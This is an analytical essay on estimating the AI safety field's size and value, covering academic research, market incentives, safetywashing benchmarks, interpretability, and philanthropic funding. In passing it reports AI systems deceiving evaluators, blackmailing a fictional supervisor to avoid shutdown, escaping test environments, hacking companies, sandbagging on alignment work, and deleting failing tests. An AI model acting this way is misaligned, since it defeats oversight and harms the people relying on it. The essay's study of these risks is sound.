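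| Value of SL | Academics with relevant work | After the 80% discount | Academics' share of all effort, with 110 dedicated researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,080 | 216 | 66% |
| 0.01 | 108 | 22 | 16% |

The usual counts leave out most of the effort if the higher value of SL is right, and about a sixth if the lower one is. Leaving out a sixth would hardly matter next to the other errors in the counts. SL matters this much because it multiplies both terms, so a tenfold error in SL makes a tenfold error in the answer, but moving from the bottom to the top of Leech's range for the number of academics raises the answer by less than a quarter. CS also matters a good deal, since three-quarters of the 1,080 come from capabilities research.

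Nobody can measure SL today, because that would require knowing which problems advanced AI will pose and which current methods will solve them. Leech acknowledges this, writing that if short-term and long-term safety are different kinds of problem, the relevance of academic work is close to zero and a smooth discount makes no sense. He also warns that the average results of his models "are not to be trusted". The formula is therefore useful for finding out why two people disagree, but it isn't evidence for either view.

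Leech tried to keep his estimate low. He excluded the best-known university centres for AI safety because he had already counted them in the dedicated field, and he gave academia no credit for influencing policy or for its many senior researchers, who could train newcomers. He also named two conditions that have become easier to judge since 2020. The first is whether advanced AI will come from scaling up existing methods. The most capable systems of 2026 are much larger descendants of the neural networks that academics were studying in 2020, which is a reason to choose a higher value for SL. The second is how soon AGI will arrive. Leech thought that if AGI was very close, people should do something other than work their way up through academia, and rapid progress since 2020 has made it look more likely that AGI is close.

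### Whether unintended safety research counts

Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, replied to Leech's essay that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people who are trying to do something else won't help much with its core problems. He put the chance that Leech was roughly right at about 30%. He estimated that dedicated groups had done about 70% of the work, measured by its value.

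If 110 dedicated researchers did 70% of the work, everyone else did as much as another 47 would have. That falls between the 22 and the 216 in the example. Spread over 1,080 academics, it implies a discount of about 96% instead of 80%. Shlegeris and Leech therefore agreed that some research went uncounted but disagreed about how much. On Shlegeris's figures, the effective size of the field was about 1.4 times the number of dedicated researchers. If returns are logarithmic, an additional researcher was worth about 30% less than a count of dedicated researchers alone would imply. The correction is worth making, but it is far smaller than the uncertainty about the size of the danger.

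Shlegeris also argued that Leech's own examples weakened his case. Leech had listed nine academic contributions from about two decades, then said that two pieces of work by dedicated researchers in 2019 alone seemed more significant. Leech replied that the nine were only those he had come across, and that if even he could find nine, there were probably many more. He would have preferred to weight contributions by value, and asked whether anyone had reviewed them. He suspected that they really disagreed about how well general skill in AI research transfers to alignment, which he had assumed it does fairly well.

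Another commenter thought Leech should separate work that improves AI research in general, such as better tools and theory, from work on alignment itself. As a field grows, it splits into branches, so a falling share of new work is relevant to any one problem unless that problem becomes a focus. This would make SL shrink as academia grows. The first few thousand academics might help alignment a good deal and the next fifty thousand very little, in which case applying one percentage to the whole discipline gives too high an estimate.

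Averages can mislead in the other direction too. A reader of *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* predicted that most academic safety research would address near-term problems and do little to prevent extinction, but that perhaps 0.05% of it could be critical. That percentage is a guess, but if a few papers supply most of the value, discounting every academic by 80% describes none of them well. The same reader suggested building a better way to find those papers, which would probably cost far less than repeating the research.

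One can also accept Leech's arithmetic but object that it doesn't matter, because almost any cause has a large academic field related to it. One commenter said it would be odd to claim that animal welfare isn't neglected because so many academics study animals, even though some of what they learn is relevant. If every cause gets about the same help from related fields, counting that help doesn't change the ranking of causes.

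That is a good reply for a donor choosing between causes only if the help is about equal, which it may not be. A zoologist can have a successful career without finding out anything that improves an animal's life, while an AI researcher whose systems keep failing will find it hard to publish. The reply is also less useful to someone who has already chosen AI safety and wants to know which parts of it academics will cover anyway.

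Leech didn't think his argument should make AI safety a lower priority. He wrote that even with the academics included, the field was "extremely small relative to the investment in AI capabilities" and highly neglected for its importance. He had changed his mind only about its absolute size. He expected the gap to narrow, since junior academics were more interested in alignment than senior ones and might follow prominent researchers into it. He thought ordinary academic ambition could eventually produce more alignment research than the dedicated groups, as long as nobody declared success too early and discouraged people. The commenter who had raised animal welfare agreed about the trend but thought the growth might come from industry, without academia ever joining in.

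### Safety as part of the product

Leech left companies out of his estimate, noting that they published only about a tenth as much AI research as universities. But much of what a company does to make a model safe never appears in a paper, and companies say that the work is spread across many teams. One form of the argument is that customers pay for a lot of this work. A software firm won't keep using a coding agent that deletes the tests its code has failed. A hospital that uses AI to read scans needs it to notice when an image shows the wrong part of the body. The first is an alignment problem and the second is a monitoring problem, but the engineers who solve them may not have either word in their job titles.

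Anthropic's executives make this case most often. Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* quotes Daniela Amodei, the company's president, as saying, "No one says 'we want a less safe product.'" Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, that the company had found "synergies" between its safety research and what businesses want to buy, because "businesses value trust and reliability". Kate Jensen, a former head of sales, said that many customers chose Anthropic's Claude models because the models did what they were asked. A manager at Salesforce reported that clients in finance and health care had pushed his company towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its rivals.

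Customers can want a safe product and still choose a cheaper one, as many car buyers do. Kahn also reports that Claude won most of its business customers by being better at the tasks they cared about, especially coding. Figma, a design software company, chose it for the quality of its code, and Microsoft chose it because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better. An IBM executive worried about its price. Anthropic's sales show that a company can do safety research and succeed commercially, but not how much of that success comes from safety.

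Some of the protections that Kahn describes serve both purposes. Anthropic runs separate AI models that screen what users ask and what Claude answers, which makes it harder to extract either a company's secrets or instructions for a biological weapon. Customer demand explains other measures less well. For example, Anthropic removes some scientific papers on dangerous viruses from Claude's training data, which few businesses would notice. It probably does so for other reasons, such as its founders' beliefs or fear of the consequences, which suggests that customer demand isn't the only reason for safety spending.

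Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, academics who don't sell AI models, make a broader prediction in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, mainly because of market forces: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They also take a broad view of what research is useful. They draw on computer security for the rule that a system should have access only to what its task requires, on the study of how people use computers for the idea of making its actions reversible, and on safety engineering for circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a set limit. A count of everyone working on such methods would be far larger than McAleese's.

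Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which put its cars on the road cautiously, has the best safety record and leads the market. Cruise moved faster, had worse results and fell behind after regulators revoked its licence. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped to cause these outcomes. But regulators contributed to Cruise's decline, and car crashes are public and fairly easy to trace to the car's maker. Narayanan and Kapoor also list industries, from steamboats to meatpacking, in which companies competed by cutting safety until regulation stopped them, partly because customers couldn't judge how safe a product was. They conclude that the market will often be enough to keep products safe and that regulation should fill the gaps.

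Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, goes further and argues that competition itself encourages alignment work, because companies that want to release models quickly have a strong incentive to build better alignment tools. He writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. His main example is Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through realistic conversations designed to draw out deception, sabotage or flattery, then uses a second AI model to score the result. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said that this gave researchers a measure they could steadily improve on. Scores for misaligned behaviour fell during 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI while their models became more capable.

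The scores are evidence that companies put real effort into alignment. They are weaker evidence that competition was the reason, because xAI was competing in the same market and Rinehart calls it "a different story altogether". A model trained towards a test can also get better at passing it without becoming equally safe elsewhere. Rinehart admits that nothing guarantees the trend will continue as models improve.

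### What buyers don't pay for

Customers pay to prevent failures that they notice and that harm them. A rare disaster that mostly harms other people meets neither condition. A company also has too little reason to prevent such a disaster, because it can't lose more than it is worth. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) calculates how much this lowers the company's safety budget. In its example, removing a 1 in 10,000 chance of $5 trillion of damage is worth $500 million to society but only $40 million to a company that would go bankrupt if it lost $400 billion.

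Baker then allows for diminishing returns. His figures imply that every $20 million spent on safety cuts the risk to a tenth of what it was. If s is spending in millions of dollars and L is the expected loss before any spending, also in millions, the expected loss that remains is

L × 10^(−s/20)

It makes sense to keep spending until another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. That point is $13.3 million for the company, with L = 40, and $35.2 million for society, with L = 500. Although the company has less than a tenth of the incentive that society would want, it spends more than a third of the ideal amount. Someone who looked only at budgets might therefore think the market was doing a reasonable job.

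If the company stops at $13.3 million, society still faces an expected loss of about $109 million (Baker gives $122 million, which doesn't follow from his other numbers). At $35.2 million the expected loss would be $8.7 million, so the company leaves more than twelve times as much risk as it should. These amounts are invented, and a different curve would give a different gap. But the example shows how a company could pay for a lot of uncounted safety research, as the commercial argument predicts, and still leave most of the avoidable catastrophic risk in place.

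### If companies would do the work anyway

Commercial incentives also affect what a donor's money achieves. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* (2026) argues that companies fund safety research up to the level that suits them commercially, so outside funding for similar work mostly replaces theirs. Suppose a company plans to spend $50 million on monitoring its models, and a donor pays a nonprofit $10 million to develop methods the company can use. If the company then cuts its own spending to $40 million, the donor has saved the company $10 million and added nothing to safety. The neglectedness ratio doesn't account for this, because it treats everyone else's spending as fixed when a donor gives more.

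Few cases will be that extreme. A company may not know about or trust the nonprofit's work, and an independent test has value that an internal one lacks. The post advises donors to be wary of projects that an AI company might well produce itself within a couple of months, which seems sensible. The post exempts ambitious alignment research with no early commercial use, methods for checking whether countries are obeying an AI treaty, and political advocacy.

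The post has a second, more speculative argument against funding work that companies want. Small public failures alert companies, voters and governments to the danger, so research that prevents them may also delay stricter rules. On this view, such research could do slight harm while AI systems are still too weak to take over. The argument depends on the failures staying small and governments responding well to them, neither of which is guaranteed.

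Even according to this post, companies had little commercial reason to work on anything relevant to human extinction until recently, when the Hugging Face incident, in which an AI system hacked a company, and others like it made the risk harder to ignore. The post describes their safety budgets as still small. If that is right, customers were paying for a good deal of reliability when 80,000 Hours and others made their early counts, but for very little of the research those counts were meant to measure.

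## The case that little of the work counted as safety addresses the most serious risks

Work that customers pay for may do little to prevent a catastrophe, and some researchers think the same is true of much of what dedicated safety teams do. They accept that many people now work on AI safety, but doubt that many of them work on anything that would matter if an AI system became far more capable than its makers. Shlegeris applied this doubt to academics when he replied to Leech that people aiming at something else rarely help with the core of alignment.

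The most pessimistic version of this case comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". Aaron Scher, also at the institute, said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that doing so "would go catastrophically wrong". Some people at AI companies also consider alignment unsolved. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* quotes him alongside OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who thought no lab had sufficiently solved alignment and monitoring.

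These statements are about whether the methods are good enough. A field could fail even if everyone in it worked on the right problem. None of these people estimates how much safety research doesn't address the most serious risks.

How much the figure would matter depends on where new money goes. Suppose a tenth of the 604 technical staff in McAleese's count work on the most serious risks, and returns to that work are logarithmic. Someone who joins those 60 people increases their number by 1/60, and does about ten times as much good as if all 604 already worked on these risks. But a donor who funds the field in its present proportions adds only a tenth of a relevant person per salary. That is an increase of 0.1/60, or 1/600, about the same as if all 604 did this work. So if the sceptics are right, donors have a reason to choose projects carefully, but no extra reason to give to AI safety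 in general.

### Why safety research might miss the largest dangers

Researchers need results, which are easiest to get when they work on a known failure in an existing model and can measure their progress. A doctoral student can finish such a project in a year, and reviewers can check it. A study of how a system much cleverer than its overseers might hide its goals has none of these advantages. Research can therefore drift towards what people can measure and publish, even if everyone involved worries about catastrophe.

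Safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, fit this description. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 170 tested only for known failures with fixed triggers, such as a stock list of prompts for getting round a chatbot's refusals. Another 33 searched for new versions of known failures, and two looked for failures that nobody had foreseen. Most scored each answer as a pass or a fail, so a crude joke and a recipe for nerve gas could count equally as failures. Only 36 distinguished between degrees of harm. But benchmarks are naturally the most measurable part of safety research, so we can't judge from this review how far the rest has moved away from the most serious risks.

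It is also easy to call something safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happens. People assume that a paper is about safety because a safety team or a famous safety researcher wrote it. Companies under public pressure like to report safety scores that rise whenever their models improve. Academics describe ordinary capabilities work in terms that appeal to safety funders. Even an honest change in staffing can be hard to interpret, because a headcount rises by the same amount whichever kind of safety work the new staff do. In December 2026, Anthropic said it was moving more than 100 extra employees to safety projects. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, those projects cover alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

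Problems that people expect only in more capable systems have the further disadvantage that nobody can yet run the decisive experiment and customers have no failures to complain about yet. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger called most current models "pretty well aligned" and said he was still very worried about later ones. On his view, better behaviour from today's chatbots is only mildly reassuring about later systems.

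This argument was stronger a few years ago. TVW reports that advanced models have broken out of test environments and hacked real companies, and that in simulations they have tried to deceive evaluators and to blackmail a fictional supervisor who was about to shut them down. Researchers once had to reason about such behaviour in the abstract, but they can now provoke it, record it and try to train it away, so it has become a normal subject for papers. The problems they still cannot study this way are those that depend on a system being able to fool everyone who checks it.

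### How the safetywashing study worked

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed that researchers report how a method affects capabilities as well as safety. Two years later, they worked with Ren and Basart to apply a similar idea to the field's benchmarks and find out which could be used for safetywashing.

They began by giving each model a single capability score. They took 26 chat models and 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled the results so that every test had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the test results that spreads the models out the most. A model's score is

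C = w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + … + w₁₂B₁₂

where B₁ to B₁₂ are its rescaled results and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights. This one number captured 71% of the variation in the results. A very small Qwen model scored −7.56, for example, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

Next they ranked the models by capability and again by each safety benchmark, counting a higher score as safer, and measured how well the two orders agreed. With m models and no ties, this rank correlation is

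ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (m(m² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical orders give 100% and reversed orders give −100%. With four models, swapping two neighbours gives 80%.

The paper calls a correlation below 40% low. Its ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. For comparison, the paper notes that scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 82%.

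| What the benchmark is supposed to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising AI on tasks people can't easily check | QuALITY | 89% |
| Supervising AI on tasks people can't easily check | GPQA | 78% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Giving answers people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62% |
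| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Resisting human-written jailbreak prompts | HarmBench | −31% |
| Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −50% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

Around half of the benchmarks in the study closely tracked capability, though small differences in design could change the result. The Brier score, one measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge test. Another measure, the root mean square calibration error, had a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score also depends on how often the model is right, so a model can improve its score just by knowing more.

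The study counted tests rather than people and left out areas without established benchmarks, including transparency and hidden backdoors, so it doesn't support the conclusion that half of all safety research is capabilities research in disguise. A researcher can also use a capability-heavy benchmark properly, by trying two safety methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues reply that such habits don't last once a benchmark becomes popular. They point out that Google DeepMind reported one part of a bias test called BBQ as a safety result, although BBQ's designers had included that part only as a comparison.

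The study's correlation can indicate whether a problem is likely to shrink as models improve, but it doesn't measure how serious the problem is. Supervising systems on tasks that people can't check is close to the centre of the worry about superintelligence, yet both benchmarks for this did badly. Tests of bias did well, though few people expect bias to cause a global catastrophe. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to leave alone the problems that are likely to shrink and work on those that will persist or get worse. By that standard, flattery, jailbreaks and weapons knowledge are good subjects, and researchers can study all of them on current models.

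### What later studies found

The most encouraging follow-up, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), measures honesty separately from knowledge. It asks models factual questions neutrally to find out what they "believe", then gives them a reason to say something else, such as a request for a flattering press statement. A model counted as lying if it contradicted its own neutral answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with accuracy (87%) but negatively with honesty (−60%). So researchers can build a safety test that a company won't pass just by scaling up its models.

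It is still unclear what many other safety tests measure. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the relation was negative, meaning that more capable models tended to do worse. The pattern held among models released before October 2024 and among those released after.

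BBQ was again a problem, because accuracy on it correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. BBQ is often the only bias test whose results companies publish with a new model.

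The relation between safety and capability is less clear for agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that models with more general knowledge completed more ordinary tasks (a correlation of 60%) but were more likely to blackmail someone or leak secrets in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −44% between knowledge and avoiding such behaviour). When the researchers increased the number of models from 21 to 40, the second correlation shrank to −16%, but the uncertainty was too large to say whether the relation had changed. They also found a more basic fault than safetywashing in one popular test, where a program with no capability at all, which answered "unsafe" to every question, would beat five of 21 real models.

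These studies make it hard to trust a safety label on a benchmark. But several of the properties most relevant to catastrophic risk get worse as models become more capable, so the studies don't support the stronger claim that safety is mostly the same thing as capability.

### Whether the work carries over to stronger models

Some people who defend research on current models doubt that its methods will work on a superintelligence. One is Yair Halberstadt, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, who wrote *Why I support prosaic alignment* (November 2026). He still thinks prosaic alignment, which means aligning systems built with roughly today's techniques, is among the most important work anyone can do, because its purpose is to get us safely to an AI that can work out how to align a superintelligence. When he wrote, an AI aligned only with prosaic methods had just proved the Riemann hypothesis,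 which had been open since 1859. He thinks a model a couple of generations later might solve alignment too, provided people can trust it enough to ask and can check its answers.

Checking is the weak point, because a computer can verify every step of a mathematical proof, but nobody has a program that verifies whether a plan for controlling a superintelligence will work. A model could therefore mislead its overseers far more easily about such a plan than about a proof. Halberstadt partly anticipates this problem by suggesting that today's theorists turn alignment into concrete mathematical questions that later models can answer. If this works, theory and work on current models need each other, and it makes little sense to count only one as serious.

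Halberstadt also considers the objection that companies would have to slow down if they couldn't align their current models, so helping them do so is harmful. He thinks the companies have too much money at stake to wait, and would instead find superficial fixes that seem to work and then fail disastrously in unfamiliar situations.

Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a May 2026 study that used simulated misbehaviour by agents to test how well safety training carries over to new situations. Another study, from June, concerns AI systems that deliberately do poor work when asked to help with alignment research, which is how Halberstadt's plan could go wrong. Both projects use current models but are clearly about later ones. They show that companies do some research on the largest risks, though we can't tell how much from a list of titles.

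The disagreement is about how big the jump will be between systems that people can check and systems that they can't. If the change is gradual, each generation of methods only has to work on the next generation of models, but if it is sudden, years of steady progress might help very little. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues that Anthropic's efforts look excellent if its approach can solve the problem and grim if it can't.

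### Anthropic's change of direction on interpretability

Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a trained model, once seemed the best answer to the criticism that safety teams ignore the hardest problems. If researchers could fully understand a model's internal workings, they could look for hidden goals without relying on its answers. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in an earlier essay that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was "on the right track".

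Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains that in 2023 researchers found they could map combinations of artificial neurons to concepts. By 2024 and 2025, progress had become harder. Different teams were getting different maps of the same model, and a combination that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no obvious connection. Lie detectors built from these maps generally did no better than simpler ones.

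Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed course first. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems directly. Nanda said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that the team would now test its methods on measurable tasks with today's models.

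Anthropic described a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly pursued a full understanding of how neural networks work, and now gives more weight to research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, although they aren't reliable enough to be its main defence. The team is also continuing some basic science on how models think and generalise.

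Someone who thinks safety research avoids the worst risks would see this as a clear example of drift. Two of the best-equipped teams in the world each had a long-term programme on the hardest question, and both now put more effort into work that is useful sooner. A monitor that catches a coding agent hiding what it did is useful to Anthropic next month, but it may not help against a system that knows how the monitor works.

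Lindsey's reasons suggest a more favourable reading. Anthropic's models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needed to know why. Newer models can also do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. That problem gets worse as models improve, so it is the kind that Ren and Basart's study recommends working on. Eighteen months is also not an especially short horizon if much more capable systems could arrive within a few years.

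The favourable reading fits the stated reasons better. Still, a full account of a model's workings might have given real assurance that it had no hidden goals, which a monitor can't give. How much was lost depends on whether such an account was ever possible. Nanda had already argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that flaws in the best tools rule out very confident conclusions, though he didn't think researchers should give up.

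Others are still trying. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Nick Cammarata, of the startup Goodfire, could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in an early language model in 2023. In October 2026, with help from modern AI, he found one main meaning for about 70% of a sample of 500 neurons. Nanda replied that neurons that look harmless individually could be dangerous in combination, and nobody knows whether the method will work on models with millions of neurons. If it does, Anthropic and Google DeepMind may have turned away from this work too early.

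### What a fair test of "serious" work would need

How much safety research addresses the most serious risks depends on which harms count as serious. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown and, as TVW reports, calls centralised control of AI "the biggest danger". *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* accepts that society spends far too little on preventing catastrophes such as pandemics and large cyberattacks, but rejects the argument that AI will cause extinction and questions whether alignment is the way to deal with biological weapons. On that view, the most serious work includes vaccines and network security, which hardly any count of AI safety researchers covers. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would draw up almost the opposite list. A fair test would score the same projects against several such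 lists and publish all the results.

The test would also need to weigh harms by their severity. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of dangerous requests that a model answers by how often people make such requests. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 95% of hateful requests and 85% of sexual ones, but users made about 42 times as many sexual requests. On those figures, the model would answer about 130 times as many sexual requests as hateful ones. This measure is better than a refusal rate alone, but a single request might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Unless the test also multiplies by severity, it will rank the worst risks last.

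The sample should consist of projects, weighted by staff time, because counting benchmarks or papers favours work that is easy to publish. Judges should see each project's methods and aims but not the names of the researchers or their team, so that a famous safety group gets no credit for its reputation. They should also record whether they expect the problem each project addresses to fade as models improve, and check that prediction against any available data.

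Whether today's safety methods will work on later models is the hardest part to judge, but researchers could get some evidence by applying methods published in 2023 and 2024, unchanged, to the models of 2026 and measuring how much of the original benefit remains. They would have to include methods that people have since dropped, because testing only those still in use would make the field look better than it was. For systems whose work people can no longer check, the closest substitute is to have non-experts supervise a model on questions whose answers only the experimenters know. GPQA's questions were written with such experiments in mind, and researchers can still use them this way if they keep the model fixed and change only the method of supervision.

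## The case that money is no longer the main shortage

Even if everyone agreed on which projects address the worst risks, another $10 million might not produce more such projects. Some funders of safety research think the field was short of money for years but soon won't be, because AI companies are making their founders, employees and early investors extremely rich, and many of these people worry about AI. On this view, the field now mainly lacks experienced researchers and people who can judge grants. It may also lack compute and access to models that companies haven't released.

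### The $40 billion projection

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave the best-known estimate of the new money. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, though less than a tenth of all American giving.

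Berger relied on a model by Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe. In *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026), Ransohoff added the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI, then worth about $220 billion, to what Anthropic's founders and employees had promised to give, for a total of about $370 billion. If donors spend 10% of that each year, that is $37 billion a year.

The projection therefore depended on both companies listing on the stock market, so that donors could sell their shares, and on the donors spending quickly. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, questioned the second assumption in a debate with Berger that July, which the magazine Asterisk published as *What should we do about all this AI money?*. He said that in earlier waves of new wealth, even rich people who promised to be generous gave only 1% to 1.5% a year. On $400 billion, that would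 be $4 billion to $6 billion a year. But his figure seems to describe giving as a share of everything people own, while Ransohoff's describes spending from money already set aside for charity, so the true rate could easily be higher than his.

Reich's other worry was about donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them wait as long as they like before passing the money on. Berger thought these accounts paid out about 20% a year on average. Reich didn't dispute the average but said many accounts could still pay out nothing for decades. He also acknowledged that Ransohoff's estimate might be too low, because someone who expects AI to transform the world within ten years has a strong reason to give the money away now.

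Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, selling shares at $83. They closed at $97.17 on the first day and $87.64 two trading days later. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of charitable money, which the table values at $87.64 a share.

| Source | Approximate value at $87.64 a share | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable yet |
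| Shares pledged by employees, plus the company's match | $70 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| The seven founders' pledges | $118 billion | Up to a year after the listing |

The total is about $262 billion, so at Ransohoff's rate Anthropic alone would account for $26 billion a year. The founders' pledges are the largest item and the least certain, since Anthropic describes them in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

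OpenAI hasn't gone public, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this an "ill-advised moment" to do so, according to Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. In November its president, Greg Brockman, thought the company would probably be ready in 2027, as UA.News reported in *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*. The full $40 billion a year is therefore unlikely to arrive before late 2027, if it arrives at all.

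### How much would reach safety research

Most of this money will go to other causes, and so will any that safety groups can't use. Canelakes's list of Anthropic's gifts so far includes $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area, $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million for a fellowship that places young workers at nonprofits. The gift closest to safety research is $40 million for Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards but doesn't do research. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that charities for the very poor and for wild animals are preparing for the same donors. In *Putting the AI Windfall to Work*, writers at the Center for Global Development say they think they could spend $50 billion a year well, partly on vaccines.

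But safety research would need only a small share. The table applies two hypothetical shares for AI safety to an assumed $400 billion in charitable assets.

| Share of assets spent each year | Total giving | If 2% goes to AI safety | If 10% goes to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $6 billion | $120 million | $600 million |
| 5% | $20 billion | $400 million | $2 billion |
| 10% | $40 billion | $800 million | $4 billion |

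For comparison, 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* reports that Coefficient gave over $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and plans to give over $1 billion in 2026. It puts total philanthropic funding for AI safety at under $5 billion as of mid-2026. The highest case in the table would nearly match that total in one year, and only the lowest falls well short of what Coefficient gave in 2025.

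The $400 million is more than six times what *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* lists for the same funder in 2024. Some of the difference is real growth, but the $400 million probably covers policy, security and training programmes as well as research. Nobody has published a figure for research alone.

### Experienced researchers

The field has plenty of beginners. Fellowships that train people for technical safety research were on course to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the number of people McAleese counted in the whole field a year earlier. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and some leave places unfilled.

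But beginners need supervision. John Teichman, who works at the training programme MATS, interviewed hiring managers and concluded that the lack of experienced researchers forces organisations to be extremely selective. They look for people who can do useful work with little help, which rules out most new graduates. Research managers are especially hard to find, even though a good one need not be a great researcher. Senior operations staff are also scarce, and without them an organisation may be unable to hire researchers it can afford.

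Suppose a project needs one experienced supervisor, four junior researchers and $1.5 million a year. An imaginary field has 100 supervisors, 600 juniors and $150 million. The number of projects it can run is set by whichever runs out first:

min(100 ÷ 1, 600 ÷ 4, 150 ÷ 1.5) = min(100, 150, 100) = 100

A doubled budget of $300 million could fund 200 projects, but there are still only enough supervisors for 100, so the extra $150 million adds no projects. With the larger budget, ten more supervisors would allow ten more projects.

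Real organisations are more flexible than this. They can give a supervisor six juniors instead of four, or spend more on tools. Under the square-root formula for combining money and talent, doubling the money without adding researchers raises effective resources by 41%. Money can also attract supervisors. If a $200,000 raise for every supervisor in the example brings in ten more, the raises cost $22 million and the ten new projects cost $15 million. Each new project then costs $3.7 million instead of $1.5 million, so the money does about two-fifths as much good. A talent shortage therefore seems to reduce the value of extra money without eliminating it.

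Some of those extra supervisors would come from safety teams at AI companies, so hiring them would help the field less than it helps the nonprofit. The shortage should also ease as today's fellows gain experience. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. Whether the shortage eases soon enough depends on how quickly AI becomes dangerous.

### People who can judge grants

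Donors also need grantmakers to decide where the money goes. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but that only a tiny number of people could find and check projects for them. He wrote that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that if Coefficient hired one person fewer, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

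Most estimates put the number of people doing this work full time at around 50. If they had to direct $1 billion a year, each would handle $20 million. Directing $4 billion a year at the same pace would take 200 people.

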